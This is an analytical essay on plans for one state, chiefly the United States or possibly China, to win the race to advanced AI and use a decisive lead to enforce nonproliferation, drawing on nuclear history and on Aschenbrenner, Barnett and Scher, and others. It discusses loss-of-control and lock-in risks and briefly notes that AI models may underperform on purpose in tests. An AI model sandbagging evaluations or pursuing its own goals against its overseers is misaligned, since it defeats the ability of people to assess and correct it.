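# Plans in which a single state wins the race to advanced AI and then secures the world

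## What it means for one state to secure the transition to advanced AI

In single-state plans for advanced AI, one government, usually that of the United States, gets very powerful AI before anyone else and uses its lead to stop others from building dangerous systems. Many of these plans combine threats with an offer to share access to the AI, or the wealth it creates, with countries that hold back.

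The plans concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans, and above all superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Developers train and run AI on compute, meaning specialised chips and data centres. Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. A government that wants to be the only one with the technology must therefore guard both the data centres, with their scarce hardware, and the file that contains the weights.

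In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), name four catastrophes that any plan should avoid. These are loss of control to AI systems that pursue their own goals; misuse, for instance by terrorists who get help in making biological weapons; war between great powers over AI; and lock-in, in which one set of rulers or values becomes very hard to change. Alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, addresses loss of control, but the other three dangers would remain even if alignment turned out to be easy.

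### Why somebody might have to end the danger

Strategists use "theory of victory" to mean an account of how a strategy leads from the present to a winning end state. In AI governance, that end state is one in which the danger has fallen to a low level and stays there. Convergence Analysis, a research group, argued in a 2024 essay that the end state must be secure for a very long time and leave humanity free to change its mind later. The group also required the strategy to be plausible and to specify what people should do, so hoping for an unforeseen technical barrier does not count.

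The demand for long-lasting security arises because even a small annual risk adds up. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is *p* each year, independently of other years, the chance of avoiding one for *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for a century is about 37 per cent, and the average time until one occurs is 1/*p*, or 100 years. Convergence Analysis wants an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years, which means an annual risk of a few tenths of a per cent at most.

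The calculation's weakness is that it holds *p* constant. If the risk starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every decade, the total never exceeds 20 per cent. Much of the disagreement about single-state plans is over whether the risk can fall without anyone able to enforce safety on the whole world. Supporters of defensive acceleration, who want to build protective technologies such as better biosecurity before the dangerous ones, think it can. Barnett and Scher doubt it, since they expect biological weapons to remain much easier to make than to defend against.

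Those who share that doubt speak of an acute risk period, by which they mean the time in which someone could build AI that causes a global catastrophe and nothing reliable prevents it. (*Acute Risk Period*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, uses the phrase more broadly for any time in which humanity could destroy its civilisation, including by nuclear war.) In an appeal to donors, MIRI (2017) argued for ending that period. It reasoned that nobody yet knows what a good long-run future looks like, and that people who make irreversible choices about it under time pressure will probably choose catastrophically badly. Humanity therefore needs a stable period in which to think, and it cannot have one while some laboratory might end the world next year, so somebody has to remove the immediate danger first. MIRI expected this to require a new technology, which a careful project would develop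 with the help of an AGI that had only the minimum capability needed, because every extra capability makes alignment harder.

This argument does not imply that the actor must be a state. In 2017 MIRI thought that anyone from a small Silicon Valley startup to a large multinational collaboration might build AGI. To conclude that it must be a government, one has to add that private firms cannot protect their weights from foreign intelligence services, or that only a state has the means to make other states stop. Barnett and Scher accept something close to the first premise, and they expect governments to step in anyway once AI affects the military balance.

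### The plan as a chain of five steps

However its advocates dress it, the plan needs five things to happen in order.

1. Gain the lead. The government merges the country's leading AI developers, or backs one of them, and pushes towards AI that can do AI research itself. If better AI then produces better AI researchers, progress feeds on itself in what people in the field call an intelligence explosion, and a lead of months could become very large.
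2. Keep it. Export controls hold down rivals' compute, and tight security protects the weights and the algorithmic secrets behind them. The government must also know how far ahead it is. Barnett and Scher think this hard, since rival developers, or the models themselves, may underperform on purpose in tests.
3. Turn it into power over rivals. The goal is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all of them. It could be military, economic or technological. Barnett and Scher also ask whether a demonstration of strength, coupled with credible promises, might do the work without violence.
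4. Stop others from building. The winner sets up a nonproliferation regime, that is, rules, inspections and penalties that keep a dangerous capability from spreading.
5. Decide what comes after. The winner may by now head what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making authority at the top and no effective rival. It can keep that position, share it, or hand it to some wider body.

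The plan works only if every step succeeds, so its overall chance of success is lower than the chance at any single step. For example, if there were five steps, each with a four-in-five chance given success at the steps before, the plan would succeed about one time in three. The steps also conflict with each other. Hurrying to gain the lead leaves less time for alignment, and the secrecy that protects the lead makes promises to rivals harder to believe. Some failures are also worse than others. A government that never gets ahead has wasted money and intensified an arms race, but one that succeeds at every earlier step and then governs badly may leave nobody able to undo the damage.

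### The nuclear template

Much of this reasoning has a precedent in the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, and scientists, officials and philosophers argued over what to do with the monopoly while it lasted.

According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had directed American wartime science, expected the American and British lead in atomic weapons to last three or four years at most. They held that only international agreements against secret research and surprise attack could bring safety from the bigger bombs to come. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, close to their estimate. Inside the Truman administration, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and Secretary of Commerce Henry Wallace wanted to share atomic secrets with Moscow because they thought a continued monopoly would breed suspicion and then an arms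 race. George Kennan of the State Department replied that nobody could trust the Soviets and that it would be foolish to give up the advantage.

The US State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) developed the official answer. Usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, it was largely the work of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. It separated "safe" from "dangerous" atomic activities and proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. According to the encyclopedia entry *Baruch Plan*, the aim was for this body to develop atomic energy for peaceful ends and be the sole owner of the technology, not to outlaw nuclear weapons.

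Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, proposed a version of this idea to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, told the delegates that they had to choose between "World Peace or World Destruction". Under his plan, inspectors would examine nuclear facilities everywhere, and the controlling body would decide by majority vote, outside the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the system was working.

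Moscow wanted the order reversed, with a ban and the destruction of existing bombs before any controls, and neither government would go first. The Soviet papers in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, paid close attention to the Soviet position at the United Nations but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or even desirable. It is therefore hard to blame the plan's failure on its terms alone, though they were easy to criticize. Nuremberg.media's *Baruch Plan on Nuclear Arms Control Presented to UN* (2021), a hostile account, treats them as incompatible with any lasting balance, given that Washington already had the weapon. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) concludes that the plan was revolutionary and that it failed.

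Baruch offered to give up the monopoly, but others proposed to use it. Shortly after Hiroshima, the philosopher Bertrand Russell published an essay, *The Bomb and Civilization*, which Convergence Analysis quotes at length. Like the internationalists, Russell wanted a single authority with the sole power to make atomic bombs, but he proposed to create it through American coercion. He thought the United States should insist on disarmament everywhere except at home and among close military allies, and "if one or two wars were necessary, they would be brief". The result would be a new League of Nations under American leadership. Russell's proposal already contains the later steps of the AI plan, including the assumption that the winner will build something the losers can live with.

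Albert Einstein rejected the policy as preventive war, an attack on the potential enemy while the monopoly lasted. He wrote that no military leader had suggested the United States could force a Russian surrender without a ground invasion of Europe and Asia that would bring heavy losses. He also thought victory would leave Western Europe in ruins and the Americans policing the Soviet Union for generations. If he was right, the United States had completed the first two steps of the chain but not the next, because it could not turn its lead into power over its rival without unacceptable consequences. Washington never tried Russell's policy, so we can't tell from this episode whether enforcement would have worked.

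Convergence Analysis lists several ways in which AI differs from the atomic bomb. Powerful AI would also bring medicines and economic growth, so it is harder to ask anyone to give it up than a bomb, which has only one use. Thieves can copy a trained model, so a monopoly could end much faster than it did in the 1940s. People also fear that AI could escape its owner and pursue its own aims, which no one feared of a bomb. However, AI may strengthen defence, whereas one atomic bomb cannot shoot down another.

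### How writers have classified the AI plans

Convergence Analysis's three theories of victory are a moratorium, defensive acceleration, and an "AI Leviathan", which is modeled on the American nuclear monopoly. The Leviathan, named after Thomas Hobbes's all-powerful sovereign, is a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with AI, that has the power to enforce safety on everyone. The first developer could create one alone, as Russell had wished for the bomb, or several powers could choose to pool their authority, so the category includes more than single-state plans. The Leviathan's main weakness is lock-in, since a mistake in its construction might be impossible to correct.

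Convergence Analysis also proposes that a Leviathan is not worth building when the chance that the first powerful AI has bad goals exceeds the chance that a moratorium would succeed without it. The chance of bad goals should instead be compared with the chance that the moratorium fails. Suppose the AI has a 30 per cent chance of going wrong and a moratorium has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding. Under the original rule, the Leviathan is not worth building, even though it has a 70 per cent chance of going well. Even the corrected comparison favours the Leviathan too much, because a failed moratorium need not end in disaster.

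In December 2024, Martin, Bullock and Katzke turned from end states to nearer-term policy in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*. Their single-state option is "Strategic Advantage": the United States, or a small coalition of allies, nationalizes the AI laboratories in law or in effect, races to build aligned AI, and becomes an accountable "hyperpower". They compare it with cooperative development under regulation and with a global moratorium, under different assumptions about how hard alignment is and how soon transformative AI arrives. In their comparison, Strategic Advantage does best when alignment is easy or moderately hard and the technology is less than about five years away. If it is further away, racing early provokes hostility without securing the advantage any sooner. They judge Strategic Advantage to carry the most intrinsic risk of the three.

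They deliberately start with no preference among the strategies and assume that all of them are feasible, so their comparison shows which strategies each variable favors but not which one is best. They also find that a government can move from cooperation to Strategic Advantage far more easily than back again. That is a reason to wait before pursuing Strategic Advantage, but a lead takes years to build, and a government that waits until it is sure the technology is close may be too late.

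Barnett and Scher describe the most specific version, the "US National Project". A national project is frontier AI development that one government owns, directs or closely controls. In their scenario, the project keeps powerful AI from adversaries, chiefly China and terrorist groups, while racing to superintelligence. If the superintelligence is "miraculously" aligned, the United States uses it to quash competing projects and perhaps to force other nations into an American-led regime. Barnett and Scher know the plan mainly from its advocates, above all Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued for it in 2024, and they concede that they may have misread some of them. They do not endorse the plan and prefer a worldwide halt. In their judgement, its risk of misuse is low and its risks of war, lock-in and loss of control are high, and they count seven ways it could fail. MIRI's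 *Summary*, a plain-language version of the study, puts the world as of April 2026 in a different scenario, "Light-Touch", in which governments leave most decisions to the companies.

Barnett and Scher think that a government that had gathered all domestic AI development into one project could stop it more easily, because it would have fewer developers to coordinate, and could then turn to enforcing a halt. Martin, Bullock and Katzke are less hopeful, because they expect the race itself to have destroyed the trust that an international halt would need. Both claims could be true, since the first is about stopping at home and the second is about persuading rivals to stop as well.

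All these writers allow for soft nationalization, in which a state gains control over private AI companies through contracts, equity stakes, security rules and legal orders without taking them over. Whether a plan belongs in this family therefore depends less on who owns the laboratories than on who holds the decisive lead and who answers to whom. In a plan that rests on a company, a private firm holds the lead, and its chief executive and board decide how to use it, even if they count on their government to deal with foreign rivals. In a plan that rests on an alliance, several friendly governments share command and benefits, so none can act alone, but the main rival is kept out. A plan that rests on an international body brings the rival in, as Baruch proposed for atomic energy, and puts every government under the same inspectors.

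## The case for an American project that wins, polices and shares

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 165-page essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, contains the fullest argument for an American single-state plan. Aschenbrenner had previously worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI smarter than its makers. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, pointed out that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the essay's forecast. His financial interest is a reason to check his reasoning, but it doesn't show that the reasoning is wrong.

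### Why a lead of two years could be decisive

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to supply billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human ones, who would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would be equal to at least twenty or thirty years of military progress at the ordinary pace.

Aschenbrenner puts the American technological lead over Iraq in the Gulf War of 1991 at about that much. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery, although attackers usually want three to five times the strength of an entrenched defender. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. He gives its losses as 292 dead and 31 tanks, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead and more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks.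 The coalition had guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and through dust. None of these was miraculous, and he concludes that superintelligence would not need to produce miraculous technology to give a decisive advantage either.

The Gulf War comparison supports Aschenbrenner less than the figures suggest. Coalition aircraft had bombed the Iraqi army for more than five weeks before the ground war, and coalition crews were much better trained, so technology doesn't fully explain the result. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks tiny drones and better sensors could find and disable even a nuclear power's submarines and missile launchers, but other analysts dispute this. The victory also didn't settle the conflict with Iraq. The winners left Saddam Hussein in power and sent inspectors to look for his weapons programmes, and in 2003 the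 United States invaded over weapons that Iraq turned out not to have.

An American lead matters only if a rival is close behind, and Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that China could be, although many people in the industry thought American export controls on chips had left it unable to compete. China could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, at perhaps two to three times the cost for the same performance, and in ten years it had added roughly as much electricity generating capacity as the entire United States has. He thought American laboratories' better algorithms could be worth perhaps ten or even a hundred times as much computing power within a few years, but that Chinese spies could easily steal them because the laboratories guarded them so badly. The essential recipes, he wrote, could be explained in an hour's phone call. If spies stole the weights of an automated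 AI researcher, China could start an intelligence explosion of its own.

Later evidence supports Aschenbrenner better on theft than on chips. In April 2026, Andrew Lohn told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that China's motives for stealing AI had been limited until recently but were growing (*Andrew Lohn Testimony*, 2026). He said the best models had begun to give a tactical advantage in cyberattacks. China could not try out Anthropic's Mythos model, so it would have to steal it to learn what it could do, and the companies held thousands of newly found software vulnerabilities. On this account, Aschenbrenner was right about the trend but dated it too early. The same commission reported in November 2026 that a large gap in computing power remained, mainly because of the export controls, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*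 (2026). So China had not outbuilt the United States, although its companies had rented time on Nvidia chips in Malaysia and other countries.

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win partly because he thinks superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. Every past dictator has needed soldiers and police, who might refuse an order. A ruler with superintelligence could replace them with robots that always obey, and use AI to watch each citizen for signs of disloyalty. Aschenbrenner says he supports democracy because he does not know what the right values are, and wants a system in which people can find out that they were wrong.

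### Why treaties would fail and a bargain might hold

Aschenbrenner calls it fanciful to hope that Washington and Beijing will agree to hold back, because breaking out of such a treaty would be too easy and too tempting.

A little algebra, which he does not use himself, makes his point clearer. Suppose a government that cheats has a probability *p* of gaining a decisive advantage before the others notice and respond. Winning is worth *V* to it, and getting caught means a loss of *C*. On average, cheating leaves it better off whenever *pV* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. If *V* is ten times *C*, cheating is worthwhile at any *p* above one in eleven. Each government can make the same calculation about its rival, so even one with no wish to cheat has reason to fear that the other will.

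Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1980s avoided this trap because *V* was small. Both sides kept thousands of warheads, so a secret crash programme to build more would not have let either one win a war. Aschenbrenner thinks that a world with no nuclear weapons would be much less stable, because the first state to cheat would dominate the others, and he expects AI to resemble that world. He also cites the naval limits agreed after the First World War as an example of disarmament that broke down amid rapid technical change.

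The weak point in the argument is *p*. Aschenbrenner predicts that the largest training cluster will cost a trillion dollars and draw 100 gigawatts, which would be hard to hide from satellites. In his favour, he also attributes at least half of AI progress to better algorithms, which satellites cannot detect. Early critics added that a treaty on superintelligence would avoid the dispute over who should disarm first, which stalled the Baruch Plan, because nobody has superintelligence to give up yet and neither side can be certain of winning. Aschenbrenner argues against a safety treaty in only a paragraph and a long footnote, and he answers neither objection there.

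He prefers an alliance of democracies to a treaty between equals, and wants the alliance to build what he calls a healthy lead and use part of it for safety. With a two-year lead, the United States could delay its work by six months during the intelligence explosion, or divert much of its compute to alignment research, and still be ahead. If the lead were only two months, it would have no margin, and fear of China would push it to continue without pausing. Opponents of racing doubt that a government with a two-year lead would use it to proceed more cautiously.

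Once the United States was clearly going to win, Washington would offer China and its other adversaries a deal. It would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept nonproliferation and safety rules. In the algebra, a rival two years behind has almost no chance of breaking out successfully, so it has little reason to cheat, which is why this deal might hold where the earlier treaty would not. The leader has no comparable reason to keep its promises, since nobody could punish it for breaking them. A rival that expects to lose may also strike while it can, and Aschenbrenner concedes that the incentives for a first strike would initially be "tremendous".

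He says that the United States took this path with nuclear weapons and that no other path has been shown to work. The historical record only partly supports this. The American monopoly ended in 1949 without producing a regime to control the weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, when the Soviet Union had a large arsenal, and the two countries sponsored the text together. American military power later helped uphold the treaty, but it was made by two rivals that both wanted to stop other states from getting nuclear weapons.

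### The Project as Aschenbrenner forecasts it

Aschenbrenner's chapter *The Project* describes the organisation that would do all this, mainly as a prediction. He thinks the American government will not let a start-up develop superintelligence, just as it would not have let Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

He expects the mood in Washington to darken around 2026 or 2027, perhaps after an AI system hacks critical infrastructure or helps novices make biological weapons, or after investigators find Chinese spies in the leading AI labs. The project would be under way by late 2026, 2027 or 2028. The intelligence explosion would begin in 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence would arrive by 2030.

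Aschenbrenner expects the government to act late and clumsily, as it did with the Covid pandemic and the Manhattan Project. In early March 2020 New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of national income. The atomic bomb project took longer to get started. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi then waited months for a grant of 6,000 dollars, and an American committee ignored a British finding of March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable. The full effort began that December. Aschenbrenner would like the government to start a couple of years before the intelligence explosion so that it has time to secure the laboratories and merge them properly.

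The legal form could stop well short of nationalization. Aschenbrenner imagines something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture between the government, the cloud companies and the AI laboratories. The laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. He points out that private firms make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one, so even this arrangement would give private companies an unusually large role in a weapon of mass destruction. After the emergency, the companies could sell civilian products, much as Boeing drew on its military bombers to build the 707 airliner.

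He says little about the chain of command. The government would be in charge, Congress would provide checks and balances, and the Senate might confirm the most important officials. He notes that Congress and even the vice-president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and that this should probably not happen again. He does not say who would decide whether to train the next, more dangerous model, or who could overrule that person.

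Foreign countries would get one of two offers. Close allies would join the development. Britain would bring Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea their part of the chip supply chain, and the rest of NATO its industry. The model is the Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly agreed to pool their countries' work on the atomic bomb and not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. A wider group, including non-democracies, would get the peaceful benefits and a promise that the United States would not use superintelligence offensively against them. In return they would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments and accept limits on technology with military uses. The models for this offer are the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology.

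### Three other versions, and where each one stops

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on trade and security, took up part of the idea five months after Aschenbrenner's essay. Its report of 19 November 2024 made 32 recommendations, according to the news site MeriTalk. The first, quoted in the Washington Times (2024), was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The Commission's reasoning, set out in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), was that whichever country leads in technologies with first-mover advantages will tip the balance of power in its own favour.

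The Commission did not tell Congress what the country should do with AGI once it had it, and it proposed no offer to China or rules for anyone else. Its recommendations asked for checks on the safety certificates of consumer products and medical devices from China, but did not address the safety of AI. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, agreed that American leadership in AGI was vital, but as a model they preferred the Apollo programme, which drew in the whole of society, to the narrow Manhattan Project. The Apollo programme also worked in public, which might help a government that wants foreigners to believe its promises.

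The Commission has since moved on to other priorities. The first item in USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) is a new body to enforce export controls and sanctions. The AI chapter of USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, is about China's attempt to control the whole chain of AI technology from chips to models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarises the report's 30 recommendations, and none of those it describes is for an AGI programme. On AI, the Commission wants independent security reviews before anyone uses Chinese open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) in critical infrastructure or other sensitive work. It also wants companies that export advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales do not use up manufacturing capacity that the United States needs. Unlike the 2024 recommendation,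 which was about gaining a lead, these measures would help to keep one.

USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a March working paper by the Commission's researchers, had meanwhile questioned whether the race has a single finishing line. It argued that open models need less computing power to deploy, so China can use them across its factories and collect industrial data that nobody else has. Even successful controls on training compute might not prevent that advantage. If the paper is right, a country could reach AGI first and still trail its rival in much of the physical economy.

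In January 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, sent the incoming president its own plan. *Memos to the President* called for several programmes in parallel, on the grounds that AGI depends on more than hardware and that the country could afford more than one attempt. One programme would build a computing cluster on a military base near Washington, with a general in charge and the president's AI adviser overseeing it. The think tank also wanted a steering committee like the one that started American work on radar and the atomic bomb in 1940, and an infrastructure bank to attract private money. Aschenbrenner had wanted every available chip in a single effort.

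It was also blunter than Aschenbrenner about force. It proposed that the National Security Council prepare options for the president to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that rivals had turned into weapons against the United States, and that the agencies working against the spread of chemical and biological weapons also cover AGI. The Special Competitive Studies Project mentioned cooperating with other countries on security and norms but did not offer them a share of the benefits. It left the question of nationalization for the government to clarify. Its stated goal was to "secure dominance for the next century", and it did not discuss how other countries would live under that dominance or what would come after it.

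In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in AI, even if only a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and denying adversaries chips and chip-making equipment. The coalition would use military superiority as a stick and, as a carrot, share the benefits of AI with a growing group of countries that supported its strategy for promoting democracy, until the remaining adversaries were better off giving up the contest. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the advantage they had at the end of the Cold War. He stressed that the plan would be hard to carry out and would require close cooperation between companies and governments, but he did not explain how the coalition would make decisions or what would happen if a member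 stopped being a democracy.

Amodei's offer would also be harder for some governments to accept than Aschenbrenner's, because a ruler who fears elections can more easily accept a promise of noninterference than a strategy for spreading democracy. But noninterference is a problem for Aschenbrenner, who fears that AI will let dictators rule for ever. His deal would leave China's rulers alone at home and give them advanced AI for peaceful purposes. If the United States withheld anything that could be used for surveillance, it would be interfering after all. He also says that normal life can resume once the danger has passed, but he proposes no test for deciding when it has. An emergency plan needs one, because otherwise the people who hold emergency powers would decide for themselves when to give them up.

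### Whether a government has to hold the lead

Even if the United States needs a lead over China, it does not follow that its government must run the leading project. In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner gives several reasons for thinking it must, but they support different conclusions.

Aschenbrenner thinks the need for security is nearly enough by itself to justify a government project. He doubts that any private company could keep model weights safe if Chinese intelligence made stealing them its highest priority. Staff would need intensive vetting and constant monitoring, and guards would have to protect the data centres against physical attack. Much of this requires the state. But defence contractors, which Aschenbrenner himself uses as an example, already work under government security rules while staying privately owned. The need for security therefore supports soft nationalization at most.

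Aschenbrenner's argument from competition is better than it first appears. Suppose the best American laboratory is 24 months ahead of China but only two months ahead of its nearest American competitor. If it pauses for six months to work on safety, the competitor overtakes it, so it can use only two months of its lead. If the two merged, they could use all 24. But a law that bound both companies equally would do the same. Aschenbrenner rejects regulation only because he expects the situation to change every week during the intelligence explosion, with officials making decisions as if in a war. He accepts that regulation may be appropriate if AI develops more slowly, so the case for a single government project depends heavily on how fast the explosion is.

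Aschenbrenner's remaining objection is to any company head controlling superintelligence. Such a person might be able to overthrow the government without his employees' help, because AI would by then have replaced most of them. Aschenbrenner adds that the special governing structures of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He presumably means OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. He also points out that countries do not control nuclear weapons by letting many companies have their own. He trusts the constitution, the courts and the habits of a democratic army, which have been tested for centuries.

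This is a good argument against private command, and none of the rival plans has a convincing answer to it. It is a weaker argument for public command. Aschenbrenner counts generals who refuse illegal orders among the checks on government, but he also warns that a dictator's robot soldiers would never refuse an order, and the same would be true of American robots. He says the government must take charge whichever administration is in office, so the plan has to be safe under the worst president who might plausibly hold the job. That would require new checks, and he admits that hardly anyone has worked on them.

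### Whether the forecast helps to bring the race about

Aschenbrenner says that the project is coming whether anyone likes it or not. Early critics replied that making such a forecast is also an act. They drew on securitisation theory, a school in international relations which holds that something becomes a security issue only when someone with authority presents it as a threat to survival. If the audience agrees, the government may take measures that ordinary politics would forbid. Aschenbrenner was asking his readers to see superintelligence in that way, with China as the threat.

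The critics' evidence came from Nathan Sears's 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, which compared attempts to deal with dangers to all humanity, from atomic energy in the 1940s to the hole in the ozone layer. In Sears's account, the attempts tended to fail when the great powers came to treat a danger as a matter of national survival, and to do better when they saw a common threat, as with the ozone layer. The critics concluded that Aschenbrenner's essay increased the risk of the failure he feared. The comparison cannot settle the matter, because governments may treat a danger as a matter of national security in just those cases where rivalry is already severe. The rivalry would then explain both that treatment and the failure.

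Kannegieter similarly argued from the history of American foreign policy that leaders who believe a contest is existential and will end within a few years can justify almost anything. His example was the domino theory, the fear that one country's fall to communism would bring down its neighbours, which led the United States into Vietnam and into support for coups in Latin America. He also argued that AGI by 2027 was unlikely, but this part of his article has held up poorly. He noted that in July 2024 the best model scored 43 per cent on the ARC puzzles, a test of abstract reasoning on which people averaged 84. In July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5 per cent on the first version of the test. His warning about frightened leaders does not depend on when AGI arrives, and it may matter more if AGI is close.

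It is harder to show that the essay influenced anyone in government. When the Commission called for its Manhattan Project, a reader in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI* blamed the community Aschenbrenner came from, because many important people had read him. But the Commission had long worried about Chinese technology and had its own reasons for the proposal. A year later, the project was no longer at the top of its list.

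The critics would have a stronger case if China were not racing. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, Chan (2026) told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and are not aiming for AGI. The Special Competitive Studies Project had named two Beijing institutes that openly pursue AGI and had treated them as national programmes. Both may be right, since a state can fund AGI research without organising its economy around reaching AGI first. If Chan is right, an American crash programme could persuade Beijing to change its policy. Aschenbrenner expects China to wake up to AGI anyway as AI companies grow and their models improve, whatever American writers say.

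The critics' most damaging point, which holds even if the race is real, is that politicians have to start the project by convincing the public and Congress that national survival depends on speed. They must later convince the same people that the country can safely slow down if they are to use the lead as Aschenbrenner wants. Governments have found that difficult before. In the late 1950s American officials believed in a "missile gap" that favoured the Soviet Union, when the United States was actually ahead. Fear of a German atomic bomb was the original reason for the Manhattan Project. By the end of 1944 Allied investigators knew that Germany was nowhere near building one, but work at Los Alamos continued, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left on grounds of conscience.

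## The case that China could be the securing state

In the American plans, China is the rival that must not win. But if a lead in AI would let the United States secure the world, it would let China do the same, and China is the only other country with enough companies, engineers and factories to try for such a lead.

Beijing has published no plan to reach superintelligence first and then police everyone else's AI, so there is no Chinese counterpart to Aschenbrenner's essay. Anyone assessing a Chinese path has to infer it from how the Chinese state works, what it has published and what it offers abroad.

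### The means China would use

The Communist Party would hardly need to nationalize anything. It has committees inside most large private firms, state funds hold small stakes with special rights in some of them, and companies must register a chatbot with the regulator before offering it to the public. Beijing has also shown that it will overrule owners. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to begin and shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in a speech. In 2026 Beijing blocked Meta's purchase of an AI agent tool with Chinese founders, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* (2026). (An agent is a program that carries out tasks on its own.)

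An American president who wanted the leading laboratories to merge, or to stop training for six months, would face lawsuits and lobbying. China's leadership could probably get either much faster. That would ease the problem Aschenbrenner raised about domestic competition, since no Chinese company could refuse to pause on the grounds that a local competitor was two months behind. But founders who fear the state may take fewer risks or leave. In the regulatory campaign that followed the Ant decision, China's big technology companies lost more than a trillion dollars in market value.

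The usual precedent for mobilising the whole country is China's nuclear programme. China was poor, and the Soviet Union had withdrawn its advisers in 1960, yet China tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb less than three years later. But Chinese scientists already knew that both weapons were possible, and nobody yet knows whether superintelligence is. Mobilisation has worked more slowly in chips, which Beijing has subsidised heavily since 2014. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He had reason to say so because he was defending American export policy, but few specialists think China has caught up. This record suggests that mobilisation would help China most if it stayed close behind the United States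 and then overtook it, perhaps with stolen weights or while American laboratories were pausing.

China could also make up for a late start through wide deployment. Superintelligent designs for drones or missile interceptors are of little military use until somebody builds them, and China has by far the largest manufacturing industry in the world. The Commission's researchers had already warned that a country could reach AGI first and still trail in the physical economy. Aschenbrenner's scenario also depends on factories, because he expects robots to build more robot factories and produce weapons in enormous numbers. China's existing factories would matter little if the leader's robots could multiply within months. But if new plants still took years to build, a country that got superintelligence a year late with its plants already in place might end up stronger.

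Foreigners first encounter the Chinese path through open models. When a Chinese company publishes its weights, users in Jakarta or Nairobi can run the model on their own machines without paying a licence fee or fearing that a foreign government will cut them off. They may then build their services around Chinese tools and standards. But neither the company nor the government can recall a published model from a terrorist group or a hostile state. A country that wanted to stop the spread of dangerous AI would have to stop publishing its best models, and would lose much of what attracted foreign users.

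### What Beijing says it wants

China's domestic AI policy is mostly about putting AI to use. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for "AI Plus", a programme to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The targets are for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The government aims for China to become an "intelligent" economy and society by 2035.

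In October 2025 the Party's Central Committee issued recommendations for the current five-year plan (2026 to 2030). They endorsed AI Plus, called on the country to seize the commanding heights of AI's industrial applications, and asked for extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other technologies that foreigners could withhold. This is a programme for growth and self-reliance, but it could also serve a bid for superintelligence, which would require self-sufficiency in chips. The adoption targets don't show what the leadership ultimately wants, because governments tend to set targets for things officials can count, such as how many of a province's factories use AI.

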